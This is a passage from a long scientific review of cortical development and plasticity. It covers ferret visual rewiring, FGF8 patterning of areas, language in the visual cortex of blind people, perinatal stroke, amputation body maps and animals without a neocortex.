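In 1990, Sur's group reported in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* that rewired A1 had developed a map of visual space. The normal map in A1 has only one dimension because the cochlea, in the inner ear, sorts sounds by frequency along a single line. Preferred frequency changes in one direction across the surface of A1 and stays about the same in the other. The retina is a two-dimensional sheet, and rewired A1 represented both dimensions.

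The fibres from the MGN spread widely and overlap, so each cortical cell can receive signals from many points on the retina. The fibres therefore do not explain the second dimension by themselves. Sur suggests that activity selected among these connections. Neighbouring points on the retina are active together more often than distant points. If a cortical cell strengthens the synapses that are active together and weakens the rest, it will come to respond to one small region of the retina. Neuroscientists call this kind of rule Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Sur's explanation is reasonable, but the experiments did not measure changes at individual synapses.

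*Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1992) then examined single neurons. Visual cells in rewired A1 responded selectively to lines at particular angles, much as cells in V1 do. The researchers thought this had significant implications for "possible commonalities in intracortical processing circuits between sensory cortices".

Eight years later, *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) compared the two areas in more detail. The researchers showed ferrets gratings at different angles while a camera recorded small changes in the light reflected from the exposed cortex, which reveal where neurons are active. In four rewired animals, A1 contained patches in which neighbouring cells preferred the same angle. The patches met at pinwheel centres, points around which the preferred angles are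 arranged like spokes. V1 in three normal ferrets had the same features.

Sharma and colleagues used electrodes to record from 42 cells in rewired A1 and 48 in V1, and found no significant difference in how selective the cells were for angle or direction of movement. The anterior field, a neighbouring auditory area, also had visual cells with equally sharp tuning. In two normal ferrets, the same gratings produced no detectable signal in A1.

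The map in rewired A1 was less orderly than the one in V1, though, and Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization". Rewired A1 had only a quarter as many pinwheel centres per square millimetre as V1, and its patches were larger and less regularly spaced.

To find out why, the team injected a tracer into the superficial layers and looked at which cells sent sideways connections to the injection site. These cells form regular patches in V1, but in normal A1 they form a band that runs front to back, along the strip of cells that respond best to the same sound frequency.

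| | Normal A1 | Rewired A1 | Normal V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel centres per mm² | no visual map | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Average extent of the connections | 3.2 × 2.4 mm | 4.0 × 2.9 mm | 4.8 × 1.7 mm |
| Longest direction | front to back | middle to side | middle to side |
| Regular spacing | little | partial | strong |

The patches in rewired A1 resembled those in V1 in number and direction, but their size and regularity were between those of normal A1 and normal V1. Visual activity had therefore changed the wiring within A1 considerably but had not made A1 identical to V1. Sharma and colleagues concluded that sharp tuning and an orderly map are independent of each other, as the selective but intermingled cells of rat V1 also suggest.

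Sur attributes the remaining differences to intrinsic features of auditory cortex, but poorer input could also be responsible. Most of the axons that reached the MGN came from retinal W cells, whereas V1 normally gets its signals from X and Y cells. V1 might also develop a less orderly map if it received only this input. The samples were also small, and some of the intermediate values, including the extent of the connections, did not differ significantly from those of either normal area.

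*Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* (2009) reports that 15 to 20 percent of neurons in the primary auditory areas of normal ferrets are sensitive to visual stimuli. A1 may therefore have already had some sensitivity to vision, which makes its response to light less surprising. This doesn't explain the map of visual space or the pinwheels, since imaging showed no trace of an orientation map in normal A1.

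### Whether the ferrets saw or heard

A ferret with visual signals in its auditory cortex might have heard every flash of light as a noise. Pressing gently on a closed eyelid makes people see flashes, because activity in the visual pathway produces a visual sensation whatever causes it. Many neuroscientists expected that activity in the auditory cortex would likewise always produce a sensation of sound.

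Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested this in 2000 with ferrets that had the rewired pathway in only one hemisphere. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the logic. Each hemisphere normally handles the opposite half of the visual field, so the researchers could choose which hemisphere received a light. They trained the ferrets to go to one side for a sound and to the other for a light, using lights in the half of the visual field that the normal hemisphere handled. Then they presented lights in the part that only the rewired pathway served. If the ferrets had heard those lights, they should have gone to the sound side, but they went to the light side.

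To test whether signals from the lights were reaching the visual cortex by some leftover route, the team destroyed the LGN and a neighbouring visual part of the thalamus in the rewired hemisphere. This made no significant difference to performance, according to *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023). When the team destroyed the rewired A1 instead, the ferrets' responses to light on that side fell sharply. Their responses to sound remained good, presumably because the auditory cortex in the other hemisphere was intact. The ferrets had evidently been using A1 to respond to light.

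They could also distinguish gratings with coarser and finer stripes, but their acuity was lower than through the normal visual pathway. The researchers did not establish whether the lower acuity was due to the eye's signals, the MGN or the cortex.

The ferrets grouped lights seen through A1 with ordinary lights and not with sounds, though the experiment can't show what they experienced. One reason for the grouping may be that A1 in the rewired hemisphere had received little sound since birth. The parts of the brain that receive its output had developed with activity driven by what the eyes saw, and Sur thinks they may have become visual as well. The result is therefore good evidence against the idea that activity in A1 always signifies sound, but it doesn't show that A1 alone determines what its activity means to the animal.

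In the same year, Frost and colleagues at another laboratory published a parallel study of hamsters, in which animals with a visual pathway rewired through auditory cortex could tell visual patterns apart. Sur treats the results as similar to those in ferrets. Researchers recording from hamsters later found that some cells in rewired A1 resembled V1 cells more closely than those in rewired ferrets did, and that some responded to both light and sound.

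Rewired A1 could evidently adapt to vision, but its processing of sound suffered. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* (Pallas, 2017) describes ferrets in which visual signals had taken over only part of auditory cortex. Neurons that still responded to sound needed louder sounds and were less selective for frequency, and the map of frequency had almost disappeared. Cells that responded to both light and sound had replaced some of those that responded only to sound. Pallas suggests that the two maps interfere because one is organised by position in space and the other by frequency. In areas that combine senses successfully, both senses use a map of space.

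### Three explanations of the ferrets

The boldest explanation is that the whole neocortex runs one algorithm, which learns from whatever input it receives. An account from Georgia State University, where Pallas later worked, comes close to this view, describing the circuits in different areas as very similar and able to use "whatever inputs are available". The sharp tuning for the angles of lines is strong support, since the ferret's auditory cortex did not evolve to process vision. Sharma and colleagues accept a common explanation of this tuning, in which thalamic fibres give a cell a slight preference and recurrent excitation amplifies it. Douglas and Martin proposed the same amplification for the canonical microcircuit, so the ferret results suggest that A1 has a similar amplifier.

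Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur were more cautious, writing that primary sensory areas may perform "certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". Vision and hearing present some similar problems at this stage. A rising note moves along the receptors of the inner ear much as a moving edge crosses the retina, so a circuit that detects one might need little adjustment to detect the other. Makin and Krakauer likewise think that A1 already had a general operation and applied it to a new input. If so, V1 and A1 share a computation, but motor or prefrontal cortex may do something else.

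A third possibility is that much of the organisation comes from the input. Nearby points on the retina tend to be active together, and a simple Hebbian rule, combined with local excitation and wider inhibition, could turn that correlation into maps and tuned cells in many kinds of tissue. When researchers transplanted a third eye onto a tadpole's head, its axons competed with those of the frog's own eyes for space in the tectum. The tectum then developed stripes for different eyes, resembling the bands in monkey V1. Normal frogs don't have these stripes, and the tectum isn't cortex. An area that organises itself around its input therefore need not contain a special cortical algorithm.

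The ferret evidence fits the second explanation best, with a contribution from the third. V1 and rewired A1 produced the same specific kind of selectivity, which is a closer similarity than both adding up weighted inputs. This similarity also makes a shared learning rule more likely, at least early in life. But V1 and A1 are among the pairs of areas most likely to have something in common, because both are primary sensory areas with a clear layer 4 and both receive signals from a sense organ through a relay in the thalamus.

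Nobody has shown the same for prefrontal cortex given raw visual input. That would be a much harder test of a common cortical algorithm, because prefrontal cortex normally works on signals that other parts of the brain have already processed. The closest result is a transplant experiment that Sur describes. Limbic cortex from 12-day rat embryos, moved to the somatosensory area, could accept the inputs and make the molecules typical of its new location. This suggests that cortex outside the sensory areas is also flexible at a very early stage. It doesn't show that the transplant learned to process touch, or that prefrontal cortex could learn to see after its own connections had begun to form.

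### Moving areas with a protein

While Sur's group changed the input, other researchers looked for Rakic's protomap. By the late 1990s they had some evidence for it in several genes that are active in some parts of the embryonic cortex but not others before the thalamic fibres arrive. *The Developing, Aging Neocortex* reports that these patterns looked undisturbed in mutant mice whose thalamic fibres never reached the cortex. But the patterns might have nothing to do with where the areas later form. To show a link, researchers had to change a signal in the embryo and find that the areas had moved.

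Fukuchi-Shimogori and Grove (2001), in *Neocortex patterning by the secreted signaling molecule FGF8*, did this in mice. Cells at the front of the embryonic forebrain release the protein FGF8, which spreads backwards through the developing cortex. Its concentration is therefore highest at the front, so it could signal to each dividing cell where it is. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori (2003) pointed out that embryos lay out other structures in a similar way, using signalling proteins from a centre at the edge of the tissue.

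An example with invented numbers shows what such a gradient predicts. Suppose the concentration is 16 at the front edge and halves with every tenth of the distance to the back, and that somatosensory cortex forms wherever the concentration is between 4 and 2. The concentration falls to 4 at two tenths of the way back and to 2 at three tenths, so somatosensory cortex occupies the third tenth. If the concentration at the front edge is 32 instead, the band moves back to the fourth tenth, and if it is 8, the band moves forward to the second. Adding another source of 16 at the back edge creates a second band at the same distance from that edge, so the brain has two somatosensory areas.

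Fukuchi-Shimogori and Grove tested all three changes. They used electrical pulses to get genes into the brain cells of living mouse embryos, then let the mice develop. They had to wait because the areas become visible only after birth, according to UChicago Medicine's *A new model of cerebral cortex* (2001). Strengthening the FGF8 signal at the front moved the borders between areas backwards, and weakening it moved them forwards. When they added a new source at the back, parts of the map appeared twice. A Grantome summary of the group's research grant describes extra fields of barrels in these mice, in a place where barrels do not normally form.

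The shifts have been easier to reproduce than the duplication. In *Sp8 exhibits reciprocal induction with Fgf8* (2007), another team added FGF8 to mouse embryos on day 11.5 and examined the areas a week after birth. Adding it towards the back and near the midline stretched the somatosensory area in seven of ten brains, while adding it towards the back and side split the barrel field in two of nine. The team never saw a duplicate set of barrels and suspected that one forms only under unusual conditions.

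FGF8 works partly by controlling other genes, including NR2F1 (also called COUP-TFI), which promotes the development of areas towards the back of the cortex. FGF8 reduces NR2F1's activity near the front. The first mice without NR2F1 seemed to have a cortex with no areas. But *Structural and Functional Aspects of the Neurodevelopmental Gene NR2F1* explains that thalamic fibres had failed to connect with layer 4 in those mice, so the missing input might have been the cause. Researchers then deleted the gene only in the cortex, which removed any effect from the thalamus. All the sensory areas were present but much smaller. *The microRNA miR-21 Is a Mediator of FGF8 Action* reports that the motor area had expanded massively, taking space from somatosensory cortex.

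Evidence from human tissue is much weaker. *FGF8-mediated gene regulation affects regional identity in human cerebral organoids* describes adding FGF8 to organoids, small balls of human brain tissue grown from stem cells. The protein made some genes typical of the back of the cortex less active and some typical of the front more active, but it had only a limited effect on which area the tissue resembled overall. Organoids don't form separate areas as a real cortex does, and the FGF8 did not come from one end, so the experiment only loosely matches the one in mice.

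The FGF8 experiments rule out a completely blank protocortex. They are less of a problem for a common cortical algorithm, because a gradient could determine where an area lies without giving it a computation of its own. Sur notes that the early genes also help attract the appropriate fibres from the thalamus and direct an area's outputs. If that were all they did, the genetic map would set the positions and connections of areas that were otherwise identical. Testing whether the areas are identical requires comparing their cells and internal wiring, not just locating their borders.

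### A map that input revises

Most researchers came to accept a combination of the two accounts. Genes set out a rough map, and signals from the thalamus then adjust the size of the areas, sharpen their borders and shape the circuits inside them. *Precision Functional Mapping of the Individual Human Brain Near Birth* similarly describes the animal evidence as showing a protomap that thalamic input refines after birth.

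Some of this refinement starts before the senses work. Guillamón-Vivancos, Aníbal-Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory modality-specific wiring of thalamocortical circuits*, describe waves of spontaneous activity that cross the thalamus in embryonic mice. More frequent waves in one part of the thalamus enlarge the corresponding primary cortical area, and the waves also help form the map of the body in somatosensory cortex. In monkeys, according to *Cell lineage analysis with somatic mutations reveals late divergence*, removing visual input to the cortex before birth shrinks V1 and shifts its border with the next visual area.

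The thalamus may even affect how many neurons an area has, which could help explain the unusually high count that Rockel and colleagues found in primate V1. Sur reports that the embryonic tissue that produces V1 makes cells at a notably higher rate, and that fibres from the thalamus can make cells in such tissue divide more. If this accounts for the high count, one of the clearest structural differences between cortical areas depends partly on input.

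Researchers are still investigating the balance between genes and input. They do not fully understand the outside influences on how cortical regions form, according to *Spatially defined axonal guidance in neural organoids with micropatterned microfluidic channels* (2026). In *Two gradients, one cortex*, Paxinos and Kassem (2026) discuss evidence that the thalamus has a larger role than the early work on mutant mice suggested. In that research, fibres from the parts of the thalamus that relay the senses seem to switch on genes typical of sensory cortex, while cortex without these fibres follows a default programme typical of association areas. In the main test, researchers deleted genes within the cortex, which stopped the thalamic fibres from arriving. The deletions could also have changed the cortex directly, so the test does not yet clearly show that the fibres are responsible.

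If thalamic fibres do carry chemical signals of this kind, the ferret surgery left those signals largely in place, because the fibres that reached A1 still came from the MGN. The surgery mainly changed the fibres' activity. That could be another reason why rewired A1 kept some of the layout of auditory cortex. An area might therefore change more than these experiments showed if both its activity and its chemical signals came from a new source.

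## Blindness, amputation and early brain damage in people, from 1996

Sur's group rerouted visual input in ferrets, an experiment no one could do on human infants. Researchers can instead study people who lost their usual language areas to a stroke around birth, people who lost an arm as adults, and people born blind, whose visual cortex develops without its usual input. Early blindness alone alters how more than a quarter of the cortex works, according to *Blindness and Human Brain Plasticity* (Fine and Park, 2018).

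### Braille and speech in the visual cortex

In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues scanned people who had been blind since early life while they read Braille by touch. V1 and neighbouring visual areas became more active. Activity in those areas fell in sighted people doing tasks by touch.

In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues tested whether the extra activity helps blind people to read, which a scan can't show. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head produces a pulse that briefly disturbs the cortex beneath it. Makin and Krakauer report that pulses to the back of the head doubled the errors blind people made in reading Braille, compared with pulses fired into the air. They are wary of the result because these pulses disrupted reading more than pulses over the somatosensory area for the reading hand, even though that area must help to feel the dots.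 The effects of such stimulation also spread beyond the target.

The trouble may have been with language rather than touch. *Visual cortex recruitment during language processing in blind individuals* (Tomasello, Wennekers and colleagues, 2019) describes a later experiment in which people heard a noun and replied with a related verb. Pulses over V1 made blind people give more verbs that did not fit the noun's meaning. Sighted people made similar mistakes only when the pulses targeted the left prefrontal cortex.

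Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2011), in *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults*, then tested whether the visual cortex of people born blind processes language itself. They compared ordinary sentences with control tasks that contained less language but were harder. The left visual cortex responded more to the sentences, so mental effort cannot explain the response. The response also varied with the sounds of speech, the meanings of words and the structure of sentences, as it does in the classic language areas. They conclude that "innate microcircuit properties are not necessary" for a region to become involved in language (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2011, *Language processing in our visual brain*).

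Marina Bedny, Rebecca Saxe and a colleague found that blind children's visual cortex does not need Braille to start responding to speech. Reading Braille requires fine spatial discrimination, as vision does, so the visual cortex might have begun by processing Braille and then picked up spoken language through reading. But some of the children in the study had not yet learned Braille, and Neuroscience News' *The Plastic Brain* reports that the visual cortex already responded to speech in children as young as four.

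*Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, a review by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that the visual cortex of people born blind responds to spoken arithmetic as well as language, and responds more as the problems get harder. Partly separate regions respond to language, long-term memory and tasks that demand self-control. People with stronger visual-cortex responses to grammar also tend to do better on grammatical tasks, although this correlation doesn't show that the responses cause the better performance.

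It is less clear what the visual cortex contributes to language. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that early visual areas in blind people were active during spoken words, but fine differences in meaning were hard to detect in the pattern of activity. These areas might help more with whole sentences than with single words. Part of the response may also be to sound. In *Neuronal populations in the occipital cortex of the blind*, activity in and around V1 followed the rhythm of intelligible speech, whereas activity in regions for abstract language generally does not.

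The age at which someone loses their sight also matters. In *A sensitive period for language in the visual cortex*, Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues found that visual areas in the left hemisphere responded more to sentences than to backwards speech in people born blind, but not in people who became blind at nine or later. Xiao and colleagues, however, cite a part of the visual cortex that comes to process the identity of voices even in people who lose their sight later. *Neuroplasticity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is therefore too strict when it restricts large changes of this kind to people who lack a sense from birth.

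### Language in the other hemisphere

In almost all adults, understanding sentences relies mainly on frontal and temporal regions of the left hemisphere. Adults who have a large stroke there rarely recover their language fully, but infants can recover much more of it.

In *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke* (2022), Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues tested 15 people aged 9 to 26 who had a medium or large stroke in the left hemisphere around birth, along with 12 healthy siblings. In a scanner, participants listened to descriptions such as "A big gray animal is an elephant" and pressed a button if the description was correct. For comparison, they also heard the same recordings backwards. The siblings were right 97 percent of the time and the stroke group 95 percent, not a significant difference.

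All 12 siblings relied mainly on the left hemisphere for this task, while 14 of the 15 people with strokes relied mainly on the right. The exception had one of the two smallest injuries. The right-hemisphere activity was in frontal and temporal regions that roughly mirrored the siblings' language areas on the left.

The stroke group also did as well as their siblings on three of four language tests, including one with passive and deeply nested sentences. On the fourth, an easy test of comprehension, they averaged 98 percent and the siblings 99.7. They also had slightly slower processing and weaker short-term memory.

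These results show what is possible more than what usually happens, because Newport and colleagues chose people with few other medical problems. Makin and Krakauer point out that most people who have a stroke around birth are left with lifelong disabilities, so healthy cortex evidently doesn't take over every lost function. Some earlier studies linked the best language outcomes to keeping language in the left hemisphere, but *Right Structural and Functional Reorganization in Four-Year-Old Children* found that children with left-sided strokes had better language skills the further language had shifted to the right hemisphere.

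Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere to control severe epilepsy. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described a boy, Alex, whose left hemisphere was diseased from birth and who had never learned to speak. Surgeons removed its cortex when he was eight. He began to talk at nine, after he stopped taking his epilepsy drugs, and by his mid-teens he spoke in clear, well-formed sentences, at about the level of an eight- to ten-year-old. His right hemisphere evidently learned language by itself, unusually late, though not to a normal level.

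If any cortex could learn language, language might have settled in healthy tissue near the injury, or in a different place in each person. It went to the matching regions on the right partly because they already do some of the job. Scans of healthy adults show weaker activity on the right during language tasks, and a few healthy people use mainly the right. Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022) scanned 39 children and 14 young adults for *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing Persists*, and describe an early preference for the left that strengthens as right-hemisphere activity declines with age. An infant who loses the left regions may therefore still have half of a system that had already begun to form on both sides. Language can also shift to the right in adults who have had a stroke, but with much poorer results, and Georgetown University Medical Center, where Newport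 works, lists the reason for the difference as an open question.

Connections probably matter as well. Many of Newport's participants had enough healthy tissue on the left to keep part of the language network there, but the frontal and temporal parts usually developed together on the right. This would make sense if language depends on long fibres between the two parts, because the matching regions on the right have similar connections as well as similar cells.

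The right hemisphere normally processes the emotion in a speaker's voice, and in the stroke group it also had to process sentences. Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody*, compared 13 people from the stroke group with 11 siblings. In the stroke group, the two functions took up about as much cortex as usual, but they overlapped less than they would have if the siblings' left-hemisphere language areas had been flipped onto the right. The researchers suggest that the two functions compete for cortex. In their account, a patch that is slightly better at one function gets more practice at it and so improves further.

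Competition could also explain why language didn't move to the visual cortex after these strokes. In a sighted child, unlike a blind one, the visual cortex is already busy with signals from the eyes. The stroke cases are therefore evidence about where language goes in a sighted brain, but they don't show that visual tissue can't learn it.

### Bedny's case for a pluripotent cortex

Bedny (2017), in *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex*, drew a much broader conclusion from blind people, that human cortical areas are pluripotent at birth, "capable of assuming a broad range of unrelated cognitive functions" (later quoted by Makin and Krakauer). In blind people, visual areas can take on grammar and arithmetic, which evolved much later than sight and seem to require different operations. Bedny argued that if an area that evolved for seeing can do this, its inherited circuitry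 must leave its function open.

On this view, an area's function depends on the input it receives during development. According to a summary of Bedny's research grant on Grantome, experience and connectivity together determine this input. The visual cortex has long-range connections with frontal and parietal regions. When the eyes send no signals, input from those regions can dominate, and the visual cortex takes on some of their functions. Scans taken at rest support this, showing that activity in visual areas is more closely correlated with activity in language and control networks in blind people than in sighted people. Pluripotency therefore has limits, because an area can learn only from the signals that its connections supply.

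The main rival account holds that each visual area keeps its usual task and performs it with another sense. There is good evidence for this too. In blind people, the motion area MT responds to moving sounds and touches, and a region that is sensitive to shape in sighted people is also sensitive to shape. The account explains these areas well, but no visual task would obviously turn into parsing a sentence. Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024), in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, stress such responses to higher-level information.

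The two accounts could apply to different areas, and perhaps even to the same one. At the Vision Sciences Society symposium *The Multifaceted effects of blindness and how sight might be restored*, Elizabeth Saccone presented evidence that, in blind people, a region that usually specialises in faces comes to process language instead. But Xiao and colleagues cite studies in which the same region responded when people born blind felt faces with their hands.

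### Makin and Krakauer's three criteria

Makin and Krakauer reject pluripotency at every age, including infancy. They accept that brains change with experience, but they think neuroscientists use "reorganisation" far too freely. In their view, an area has truly reorganised only if it meets three criteria:

1. It receives a new input, or produces a new output in the case of motor cortex.
2. It performs a new computation, which the same area doesn't perform in an ordinary brain.
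3. The rest of the brain uses the result to guide behaviour.

They argue that none of the classic cases convincingly meets all three. In blindness, they doubt that the input is new, since much of the visual cortex beyond V1 also responds to sound and touch in sighted people. One team played sounds from different categories of object and could tell the categories apart from activity in the visual cortex of blind people and, less accurately, of sighted people. When sighted volunteers learned to read Braille by touch, they also used a visual region associated with written words.

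As for the second criterion, many areas seem to keep their original function. One visual region responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people and to the feel of a model hand in blind people. In three cats deafened eight days after birth, cooling an area that normally helps to locate sounds almost abolished the ability to turn towards lights on the opposite side. Cooling it had no such effect in hearing cats, so in the deaf cats the area still located things, but by sight. Cooling A1, the primary auditory area, in early-deafened cats did not affect this ability, which suggests that primary areas are harder to recruit than higher ones.

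Makin and Krakauer consider the evidence for language and arithmetic in V1 inconclusive. They think the tasks have too many confounds and that magnetic stimulation isn't precise enough to satisfy the third criterion. They also cite children who had dense cataracts removed as late as age 12. The children could see something immediately after surgery and experienced a standard optical illusion, which would be surprising if their visual cortex had switched to other functions. However, some light may have reached their eyes before surgery, and an area could add a new function without losing its capacity for the old one. In people born without eyes, connections between visual areas still follow the layout of a visual map.

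Makin and Krakauer propose that the brain strengthens existing inputs rather than reorganising. One way is homeostatic plasticity, in which neurons that receive too little input become more sensitive. Suppose a patch of visual cortex normally gets 95 units of input from the eyes and 5 from the ears, and adjusts its sensitivity to keep its activity near 100. If the input from the eyes stops, the patch must become 20 times as sensitive, and the faint signal from the ears then drives it strongly. A scan would show a large change even though no new input had reached the patch.

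However, this adjustment multiplies every response by the same amount. If sentences and nonsense each supplied 5 units before, each would produce a response of 100 afterwards. Xiao and colleagues reply similarly that they don't think turning up old inputs can explain responses that depend on the task or on how difficult a problem is. They accept the three criteria as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, but still use "reorganisation" for a change in when an area becomes active and which networks it works with, without claiming that the area performs a new computation.

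Their reply is persuasive against a general increase in sensitivity, but weaker against Makin and Krakauer's other mechanism, Hebbian learning, which could make a patch selective by strengthening some connections more than others. The first criterion is also very demanding. If a faint existing input disqualifies a case, hardly any natural change could count as reorganisation, because most of the neocortex receives some signals from several senses. Bedny's own account relies on existing connections, so showing that an input is old doesn't refute it. The important disagreement is over the second criterion, and nobody has measured what V1 computes when a blind person listens to a sentence.

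### Body maps before and after amputation

Somatosensory cortex contains a map of the body in which the hand lies next to the face. In the 1980s researchers found that after a monkey lost a finger, the cortex for that finger came to respond to touch on the neighbouring fingers. Later, in monkeys whose arms had been without sensation for years, the hand area responded to touch on the face. The results became famous as evidence that cortex serving one part of the body can come to respond to another, even in adults.

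Makin and Krakauer give reasons to doubt that the face's area of cortex invades the hand's. Much of the change in the finger map appeared as soon as researchers cut a nerve, too quickly for new fibres to have grown. Signals from the face reached the hand area through the brainstem. Silencing the brainstem nucleus that normally relays touch from the hand abolished the hand area's response to the face, but silencing the cortex's own face area did not. The change was therefore below the cortex, which was still receiving signals by its old route.

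The theory also offered an explanation for phantom pain, which seems to come from the missing limb. *The Stochastic Entanglement and Phantom Motor Execution Hypotheses* summarises work by Herta Flor and colleagues, who found that amputees with more pain had larger shifts in their cortical maps. But Makin, Scholz and colleagues (2015), in *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation*, found that pain was independent of remapping. Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues (2016), in *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand*, showed that a map of the missing fingers could survive for decades.

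All these human studies compared amputees with other people, so they couldn't show how an individual's map had changed. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025), Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, including Makin, studied three adults who were about to lose an arm. They scanned each person twice before the operation and again afterwards, for up to five years in one case. The participants moved their fingers one at a time, pursed their lips and flexed their toes. After the operation they tried to move their phantom fingers, which made muscles in the remaining part of the arm contract. Sixteen people with both arms served as controls.

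Six months after amputation, the activity pattern for each phantom finger closely matched the pattern for the real finger before surgery, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.91. The team trained a computer program to recognise finger movements from the scans made before surgery, then tested it on the final scans.

| Participant | Time since amputation | Accuracy for phantom fingers |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1.5 years | 90% |
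| P2 | 5 years | 67% |
| P3 | 6 months | 89% |

All three results were well above chance. P2 already had difficulty controlling the hand before the operation, which probably explains the lower score. The brain's lip area did not spread into the hand area in any of the three, or in 26 other people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier. There were hints that the signals for individual fingers had become slightly less distinct, and with three participants the study could have missed small changes. It is still strong evidence against a large takeover of the hand area, because it compared each person before and after the operation.

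The result from Schone and colleagues is weak evidence about Bedny's claim of pluripotency at birth, because the participants were adults whose hand maps had decades to form. The maps may also persist because motor regions still send them commands for the missing hand, so the hand area had not lost all its usual input. Schone and colleagues note that other researchers have seen remapping in children. According to Newport and colleagues, the hand area of motor cortex becomes active when people born without arms reach with their feet.

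### The learning rule and the function

The answer on the learning rule doesn't depend on which side is right about function. The simulation by Tomasello and colleagues helps to separate the two questions. It had 12 model areas for hearing, speech, vision and hand movement, joined by connections that anatomists have found in real brains. Its synapses changed by a Hebbian rule, which strengthened connections between cells that were active together.

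The team trained 13 "sighted" and 13 "blind" versions of the network on words for objects and actions. When a sighted version learned an action word such as "grasp", its V1 received a different random pattern each time, because people grasp many different things. No V1 pattern consistently accompanied the word, so few V1 cells joined the group of cells representing it. In the blind versions V1 received no such patterns, so its cells fired mainly when signals arrived from the rest of the network. The Hebbian rule strengthened those connections, and the word's group of cells spread into V1.

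With the same learning rule, the model's V1 either took part in language or stayed mostly out of it, depending on the input. Real V1 might work differently, and the model learned only links between words and meanings, not grammar or arithmetic. But it shows that V1 can take on a role in language without a special learning rule or new long-range fibres.

| | How synapses change | What an area can come to do |
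|---|---|---|
| Bedny | Experience shapes them, by a rule she does not specify | Many unrelated things, depending on its inputs early in life |
| Makin and Krakauer | Hebbian and homeostatic changes to existing connections | Only what its structure at birth allows |
| Tomasello and colleagues | A Hebbian rule | In the model, V1 joins in language when it gets no visual input |

Makin and Krakauer can accept a single learning rule for the whole cortex and still hold that V1 will always be a visual area, because V1's cells and connections restrict what the rule can produce. Bedny's view is as compatible with several rules as with one, as long as each rule lets an area adapt to unfamiliar signals.

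## Behaviour and intelligence without a neocortex, from 1976

Bedny and her critics disagree about what a patch of neocortex can learn. Their evidence doesn't show how much of an animal's behaviour depends on having a neocortex. Physiologists have investigated that since the nineteenth century by cutting the cortex out and watching what the animal can still do. Birds allow a test without surgery because they have no neocortex, and some of them solve problems that were once thought to be beyond any animal but an ape.

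### Cats and rats without a cortex

In 1976 a Swedish team described cats that had grown up without a cerebral cortex, which the researchers had removed from both hemispheres soon after birth. The adult cats ate, drank and groomed themselves adequately, and found their way around by sight and touch. Females mated and looked after their kittens, and two of the cats learned a visual discrimination in a T-shaped maze.

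*Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) draws on a 1990 review by Ian Whishaw, who spent years studying rats without a cortex. A casual observer would not notice anything wrong with these rats in an ordinary cage. They stand, climb, hang from bars, swim, play and defend themselves, and they sleep in normal postures. Both sexes can mate with normal partners. Females that lost their cortex as newborns can raise pups to maturity, although they look after them less well than normal mothers do.

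Rats without a neocortex can also learn. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes an experiment by David Oakley, who removed 98.8 percent of the neocortex from a group of rats and trained them to run to one of two doors for food. They needed no more trials than normal rats to complete the first stage of training. Rats without a cortex also quickly learn to avoid an object that shocks them, according to *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* (Shiller, 2022). Unlike normal rats, they don't then bury the object in sawdust, though Whishaw thought this might be because they are clumsy.

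The losses are less obvious but important. Shiller lists poor control of the tongue and jaws, odd postures during grooming, no hoarding of food, and trouble with some complex tasks. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review, adds that the rats often do normal things at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

In 1984, Whishaw and Bryan Kolb found a particularly clear limit to what rats can learn without a cortex. The rats could learn to swim to a platform they could see, but not to find a hidden one from its position among the landmarks around the pool. Swimming to a visible platform requires only a link between a sight and an action, but to find a hidden one, the rat has to work out a new route from each starting point. The hippocampus normally helps with this, but without a neocortex it loses most of its input.

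Kolb and Whishaw also found in 1981 that rats lost about the same abilities whether they had the surgery as newborns or as adults. The newborn rats had no cortex left to take over the lost functions, unlike an infant whose language moves to the right hemisphere after a stroke.

These results come from caged animals that were given food. A wild rat that stored no food and could not learn where things were would probably die soon. Rats also depend on their cortex less than people do. Someone who loses V1 can no longer consciously see, while a rat without any cortex can still steer by sight. Children born with almost no cerebral cortex can be awake, smile and respond to familiar people, but they don't learn to speak and need constant care.

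### Learning a skill and performing it

Removing the whole cortex makes it hard to tell whether an animal has lost the ability to learn something or the ability to do it. In 2015 Risa Kawai, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues at Harvard separated the two for a single skill. They rewarded rats for pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Over weeks of practice, each rat developed its own routine of movements to fill the time between presses and repeated it almost identically on every trial.

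The team then destroyed the motor cortex on both sides. When training resumed, the rats performed their old routines on the first day, with the same movements and timing. Other rats lost their motor cortex before training began. They could still press the lever, but they never developed the precise sequence the task required. The rats needed motor cortex to learn the skill but not to perform it. Kawai and colleagues suggested that motor cortex trains circuits elsewhere in the brain.

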